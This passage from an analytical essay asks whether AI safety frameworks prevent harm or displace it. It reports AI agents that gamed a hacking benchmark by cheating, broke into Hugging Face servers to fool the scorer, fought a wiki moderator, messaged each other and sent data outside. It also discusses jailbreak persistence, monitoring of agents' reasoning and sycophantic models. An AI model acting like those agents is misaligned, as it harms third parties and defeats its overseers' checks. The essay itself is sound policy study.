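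That conclusion would be too strong, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core set. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI models did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If unfiltered help multiplies success by 1.42, a filter that removed all of that help would cut success by 1 − 1/1.42, or about 30 percent. The cut would be 62 percent at the top of the range and zero at the bottom. So a perfect filter on mid-2025 models might have prevented a useful share of novices' successes on these tasks, but probably well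 under two thirds.

The trial has no data on experts, who could be affected differently. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can ask better questions and notice when a model is wrong, while a novice may follow a bad answer for days. Experts also start with a higher chance of success. If AI help makes success 1.42 times as likely for everyone, a novice's chance might rise from 5 to 7 percent and an expert's from 40 to 57 percent. But experts have more knowledge and contacts of their own, so their relative gain might be smaller.

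Newer models could also produce a different result. Fable 5 came out almost a year after the trial began. By December 2025, AISI was reporting that the best systems were up to 90 percent better than human experts at helping to fix failed laboratory experiments. This makes mid-2025 results a weak basis for removing a filter in late 2026. It doesn't show that the result would now change, because strong scores on written tests didn't lead to success for Hong's novices.

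The trial also left out much of a real weapons project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process. A model might help more with planning those steps than with handling cells, so a filter that blocks such help could prevent harm that the trial couldn't have detected.

### What Anthropic sees in real use

Companies see real attackers as well as the invented ones in tests. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This total is a poor measure of dangerous misuse because it covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. These were only some of the bans in that period, the ones with enough detail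 to study.

The number of bans could rise because there are more criminals or because detection has improved, and it could fall because safeguards deter people or because investigators miss them. A ban also doesn't undo what the user did before it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. They also spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen access key for an AI service.

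Anthropic stopped these operations, which may have protected others, but earlier victims had already lost their data. If it had cut off the stolen key on the third day, the criminals would have had over two weeks less to use it. The time between first misuse and a ban is therefore a better guide to prevented harm than the number of bans.

The cases described here show that people used Claude to cause serious harm through cyberattacks, an area where it had weaker protection. The weapons filters were never designed to stop cyberattacks, so these cases aren't evidence that those filters failed.

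Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers also had much less time with these models than with older ones. Fable 5 was on public sale for only about two of the months that the report covers, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to trusted organisations.

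### From blocked attacks to prevented harm

Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help from a model, and all of them would get it if there were no filter. The company installs one that blocks 95 percent of attacks in tests. Of the 1,000 people, 800 are casual users who try only once. Another 190 make up to 20 attempts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success. The last ten are experts who keep trying until they succeed.

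| Group | People | Harm each causes with help | Total without filter | Total with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 800 | 1 | 800 | 40 |
| Persistent | 190 | 5 | 950 | 609 |
| Expert | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 2,750 | 1,649 |

The filter stops 95 percent of the casual users, but 64 percent of the persistent users and all the experts eventually get past it. Total harm falls by 40 percent, or by only 34 percent if half of the persistent users who fail get equally good help from another company's model.

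A second safeguard can also help in this example. If the company closes an account after five failed attempts and the user doesn't come back, only 23 percent of the persistent users succeed, and total harm falls by 54 percent with the same filter. Real retries are also less dangerous than in this example, because people who repeat the same failed method will usually keep failing.

A filter can reduce harm by more than its test score. If a project needs three separate answers, and someone tries once for each with a 5 percent chance of success, they will get all three only once in 8,000 times. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the same method can get every answer. For weapons, the number of blocked attacks therefore matters less than whether anyone has found a method that works repeatedly.

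All of these figures depend on who the attackers are, and companies know much less about that than about their filters. Bengio and colleagues write that AI-generated content clearly does harm through scams, blackmail and sexual images, but that systematic data on how common and severe such harm is "remains limited". Researchers can't calculate how much harm a safeguard prevented without knowing how much there was before it.

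### The missing comparison

To measure prevented harm, researchers would need to follow attempts to cause harm and their outcomes over time, with and without the safeguard. They would record how many people tried, how often each returned, what help they got and what they did with it. No frontier developer appears to have published such a comparison.

Companies could collect some of this fairly easily. Before a new filter goes live, a developer can run it on real traffic without blocking anything and record what it would have blocked. The developer could then compare how often the same kinds of request appear in the months before and after switching it on. A fall would suggest that people gave up or went elsewhere, and a rise in disguised requests would suggest that they had adapted. The records would still not show what users did after closing the conversation.

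To test a fraud filter, a company could introduce it in randomly chosen regions first, while banks and police recorded losses in all regions. Scammers often work across borders, so the regions would have to be based on where the scammers were, even though their victims might be elsewhere. A similar test for biological weapons would be irresponsible because it would leave some users unfiltered, and attacks are too rare for the results to be very informative.

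A laboratory trial could fill part of that gap. Hong and colleagues compared novices using unfiltered models with novices using the internet alone. Adding a third group, with the filters switched on, would show how much useful help still gets through, including help that no filter flags as dangerous. But each group would need roughly 1,500 people, about ten times as many as Hong's whole trial, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if unfiltered models raised the share of novices who finish from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

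## Evidence that harm moved elsewhere

No frontier developer appears to have published records of what blocked users did next, so the evidence on displacement comes mainly from public disputes, accident reports and lawsuits. It falls into three grades. Displacement is documented if records show that a restraint moved a harm, or the activity behind it, elsewhere. The evidence is suggestive if harm appears where displacement would put it but nobody has traced the connection, and absent if nothing points to a connection. Harm outside a framework's reach doesn't by itself show displacement, because it might have happened there anyway.

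### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

In 2026 the Pentagon turned to other AI companies after Anthropic refused two of its demands. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and was negotiating to put it on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Anthropic agreed to lift all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Those two restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic's scaling policy covers neither subject.

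Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

At least two rivals were willing to do the work. xAI had already accepted the "lawful use" standard for classified systems that month. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on 27 February, within hours of President Trump ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

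OpenAI published extracts from its contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so that limit depends on rules the government writes. OpenAI said the contract holds the government to the rules in force when it was signed. After heavy criticism, OpenAI added a term in early March that bans deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys from companies.

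It is therefore documented that ordinary work moved from Anthropic to its rivals. There is no public evidence that harm moved too, which would require a rival's model to have done surveillance or weapons work that Anthropic would have refused. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, Anthropic refused uses the Pentagon wasn't planning, and there was no harm to displace. If the Pentagon did intend such uses, it already had xAI as a willing supplier, and Anthropic's consent would have made little difference to whether the surveillance happened.

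The Pentagon fought hard over uses it didn't intend partly because it objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Officials worried that Anthropic could change Claude's behaviour in a later version, and they cited an occasion when an executive had questioned a contractor's use of the model in a sensitive operation abroad.

Anthropic's restraint may have influenced OpenAI. The surveillance term OpenAI added is close to one of the two limits over which Anthropic lost its contract, and OpenAI might not have asked for the term without the public argument over Anthropic's refusal. This evidence is only suggestive, because outsiders haven't seen the full contract and nobody has tested how the Pentagon interprets it.

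Courts have since made it riskier to follow Anthropic's example. In August a federal judge in California set aside one of the government's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim". But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter.

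Judge Henderson, who dissented, pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. A developer that wants to set similar limits now risks losing more than one contract. The dispute may therefore have spread some restraint in March but discouraged it from September onward.

### Attackers who use open models

The substitution rate matters more for criminals than for the Pentagon because criminals clearly intend harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software originally built for security testing with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

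We would expect attackers to use open models if safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had driven them elsewhere. But we would also expect this if no frontier developer had safeguards, because open models are cheap and leave no account for a company to close. The evidence therefore suggests displacement but does not establish it.

Resold access may not move harm to another company's model. If a reseller uses stolen or disguised accounts to sell access to Claude, an attacker who buys it has got around Anthropic's checks on who its customers are but is still using Anthropic's model.

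To measure how many attackers switched, an investigator would need to know how many attackers using open models had previously been banned by frontier developers, and how many attackers those developers had banned in total. Suppose 1,000 attackers use open models in one month, and 100 of them had previously been banned. Bans would then explain at most 10 percent of the attackers using open models. If the developers had banned 400 attackers in total, the substitution rate would be 25 percent. The NCSC published neither figure. It relied partly on reports from organisations that had been attacked, which rarely know which model an attacker tried first.

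Attackers who do switch may not get equally good help. In the ExploitGym test, models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from May 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Every other combination of model and software tested succeeded on fewer than 15.

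So in May, an attacker whom Anthropic and OpenAI turned away could probably have found another model to write a convincing scam email, but not to do the hardest kinds of hacking. Refusals prevent more harm when the substitute is less capable. If 80 percent of blocked attackers switched to a model that let them do a tenth as much damage, and the rest gave up, the refusals would still prevent 92 percent of the harm.

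The NCSC's findings are consistent with this. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. If blocked attackers had found a model as capable as the best restricted ones, we might expect more attacks on previously unknown flaws, though such attacks are also harder to detect.

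### Who paid for the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers in July 2026 and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no tampering with public models and datasets. But it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

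*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym. Most already had the answers by cheating but expected that the automated scorer might detect this, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

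Hugging Face wasn't the only outsider affected. Over three months, OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki for programmers and fought its moderator's attempts to remove them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. Nolan (2026) noted in September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Later that month, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity and that some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026).

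OpenAI paused some training, locked away the model that had led the attack, and set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. In a statement after the wiki story, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it conceded that it was "past time" to define when companies should disclose such incidents.

The attack in some ways resembles a shift of harm to others, because it arose from the kind of testing that a safety framework calls for. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, while Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test, suffered much of the harm.

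However, OpenAI would probably have run such tests without a framework. Developers also have commercial reasons to measure their models' hacking ability, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped to run ExploitGym on their models. The agents had also started leaving each other messages during ordinary training in May, weeks before the attack. The evidence that the framework moved harm onto Hugging Face is therefore suggestive at most. OpenAI's account fits better with the explanation that the company neglected safeguards in its laboratory while protecting its products.

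The clean-up is a smaller but better documented example. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The records were full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

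In this case, filters meant to protect victims of hacking hindered a victim. This did little harm because Hugging Face had the skills and hardware to run a large model itself. A town council in the same position might have had no alternative. This incident is good evidence for Willison's argument that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure, though it is only one case.

OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face access to its models with fewer filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can reduce this kind of displacement by verifying defenders' identities before they need help. Hugging Face didn't object to the filters themselves, and advised other defenders to prepare their own model in advance.

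### Workers who read the worst material

Safeguards can also move harm onto the people who build them. To train a filter that recognises descriptions of abuse, a company may need people to read and label thousands of examples.

In January 2023, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label harmful text for a filter that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. Workers in Kenya read graphic accounts of child sexual abuse, murder and self-harm for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. Sama said it offered counselling, and it ended the contract eight months early.

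This is a documented case of displacement. Users saw less of this material because a small group of poorly paid workers saw a lot of it. But the work took place in 2021 and 2022, before any developer had a safety framework, so a framework can't have caused the displacement.

More recent evidence concerns social media moderators, who do similar work. In a 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues, more than a quarter of moderators had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to 2024 court documents. Those moderators were suing Meta and Sama, so they may have been in worse health than their former colleagues. Their diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among people who label data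 for AI.

Frameworks probably add little to this burden. They mainly cover weapons, hacking and automated research, and reading about laboratory methods is much less distressing than reading about child abuse. Anthropic also trains its weapons filters on artificial conversations, which reduces the need for people to collect real ones, though staff may still have to check some of the artificial ones.

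The burden on contractors is likely to be greater when a company tries to prevent sexual images or conversations about self-harm, which most frameworks leave out. A developer that responds to complaints about these harms could therefore move more suffering onto its contractors than one that addresses only the harms in its framework. Paying for counselling, limiting hours and using AI for the first round of labelling would all reduce that suffering. Outsiders can't easily tell how widely companies take these steps, because developers publish very little about who does this work or how it affects the workers' health.

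### Harms the frameworks never covered

Some critics worry that frameworks draw attention from everyday harm to catastrophes that may never happen. Two of the largest controversies of 2026 concerned harms the frameworks didn't cover, but that alone doesn't show that the frameworks diverted attention from those harms.

In late December 2025, many people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited the tool on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, regulators in several countries had begun investigating Grok or had blocked it.

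xAI's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control of its models. For this framework to have diverted attention, xAI would have to have spent money or staff on those risks that it would otherwise have spent on preventing sexual images. There's no public evidence that it did. xAI had one of the weakest frameworks of any developer, and it had promoted Grok's willingness to make sexual content as a feature. A more likely explanation is that the company didn't want stricter limits on images until the scandal made them necessary.

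Some of this harm would have happened without Grok, because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. But Grok made the images within seconds and often posted them publicly, beneath the victim's own photograph. Many users probably wouldn't have searched for a separate app, so much of the harm was likely new. Some users may have come to Grok after another company's model refused them, in which case the harm moved from one company's model to another's. Nobody appears to have measured how many did.

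OpenAI is a harder case because it has a more developed framework and more safety staff to divert. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits accusing it of hurting young users and misleading the public about safety. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win people's trust by being agreeable and imitating compassion. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it.

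OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for young people that many rivals lack. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with parental controls and stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts haven't ruled on the allegations.

It is also unclear how much of the harm ChatGPT caused. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. To separate these groups from the people ChatGPT harmed, researchers would need to compare the conversations and medical records of similar people who used different versions of the product.

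OpenAI's launch review failed to stop an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and sometimes encourage harmful ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had no specific launch test for flattery and its other results looked good. It promised to treat such behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch.

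OpenAI's review at that time had formal thresholds for biological weapons but none for flattery. This gap doesn't show that the framework diverted effort from flattery, because OpenAI might have had no test for it even without a framework. Karnofsky's account of security at Anthropic is better evidence that a framework moved effort away from other risks, but he gave no figures. To settle the question for OpenAI, an auditor would need its safety budgets and staff assignments from before and after it adopted the framework.

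In the Future of Life Institute's index, companies with better grades for their safety frameworks also tend to have better grades on current harms. We might expect the reverse if diversion were strong, but the index covers too few companies to rule diversion out.

The states' lawsuits suggest that attention to different risks can grow together. Their complaints about children also cite the attack on Hugging Face, and the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) covers both subjects. State officials started with harm to children, but besides changes to how ChatGPT treats its users, they now want courts to limit catastrophic risk by restricting the development of models that can improve themselves.

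The harms from Grok are well documented and the allegations against OpenAI are serious, but there is little evidence that safety frameworks shifted harm into these areas. Developers left these harms out of their frameworks, and other policies failed to prevent them.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research model it never meant to release. The case shows that a model can do harm without being released, but it doesn't show that a framework kept a dangerous product off the market and moved its risks inside the company.

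Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. ABC News reported that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's was the only recently reported case in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, staff had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

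These accidents would show that harm had shifted if a company had withheld a model from release because of its framework, used it internally instead and then lost control of it. No published case clearly fits that description, although harm from internal use is documented.

There is still good reason to think this kind of displacement could do a lot of damage. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce its models' tendency to attack the systems around them during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Suppose a company runs 1 percent of a model's tasks internally without those protections, and each such task is 100 times as likely to cause a break-in. Internal use would then account for about half of all expected break-ins. If the company delayed the public release but doubled its internal use to make up for lost time, the extra internal use could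 cancel much of the delay's benefit.

The same finding is evidence that safeguards can prevent harm. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the attack. An alert also might not have been enough, because staff had seen earlier warning signs without understanding them. But the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and even a much less sensitive monitor would have had many chances to detect it.

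OpenAI could therefore have reduced the risk to outsiders, without releasing anything sooner or testing any less, by extending the protections it already had for customers to its own research. Where a company can do that easily, it can keep a model internal without accepting more risk from its use there.

### How long a withheld ability stays scarce

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and that it wouldn't put the model on general sale. It gave selected technology companies and other organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. If attackers later get an equally capable model and most of those flaws are still there, Anthropic will only have postponed the harm.

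The time available depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. In late 2024 it had estimated about a year. The estimates used different methods, so the lag may have shrunk by less than the difference between them.

An average across many abilities can also hide a large gap in one of them. ExploitGym's results in May show that a model can be close to the frontier in most subjects and far behind in hacking. In August OpenAI expected many other models, including open ones, to match its models' cyberattack abilities soon, but it gave no date. Withholding a model may also lengthen the time rivals take to catch up, because they can't train their models on its answers. The published average lags mostly describe models that anyone could use, so they may understate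 the lag for an ability that a developer restricts to a small group.

Defenders seem to have made some use of the delay. Software makers issued security updates at record rates over the summer, and as of 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with Anthropic's restraint having prevented harm, but it isn't proof. Some of the updates would have come without Mythos, because other AI models were also finding flaws and the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries had warned in June that AI might transform hacking within months.

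The later rise in attacks doesn't show that the delay failed either. The attackers the NCSC described used cheap models to exploit familiar weaknesses, which they could have done whether or not Anthropic had released Mythos. Evidence that the delay only postponed harm would be a wave of attacks on the kinds of flaws Mythos could find, soon after an open model became able to find them. There was no clear sign of such a wave by early December.

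Restricted access may also have spread between companies, since OpenAI later planned similar limits on Astra's hacking abilities. But OpenAI wasn't simply copying Anthropic, because it had started a programme for trusted security professionals in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies may have reached the same policy because they faced the same problem.

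The harm prevented by withholding a model depends heavily on how long an equally capable open model takes to arrive. Suppose the withheld model could find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders fix 100 of them a month. If the open model arrives after three months, attackers can still use 700 of the flaws, so withholding the model would prevent 30 percent of the possible attacks. If it arrives after nine months, only 100 flaws remain, and withholding would prevent 90 percent.

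This assumes everyone installs the updates. A bank may install them within days, but a small hospital with no security staff may take a year, so it would still have all 1,000 flaws after nine months.
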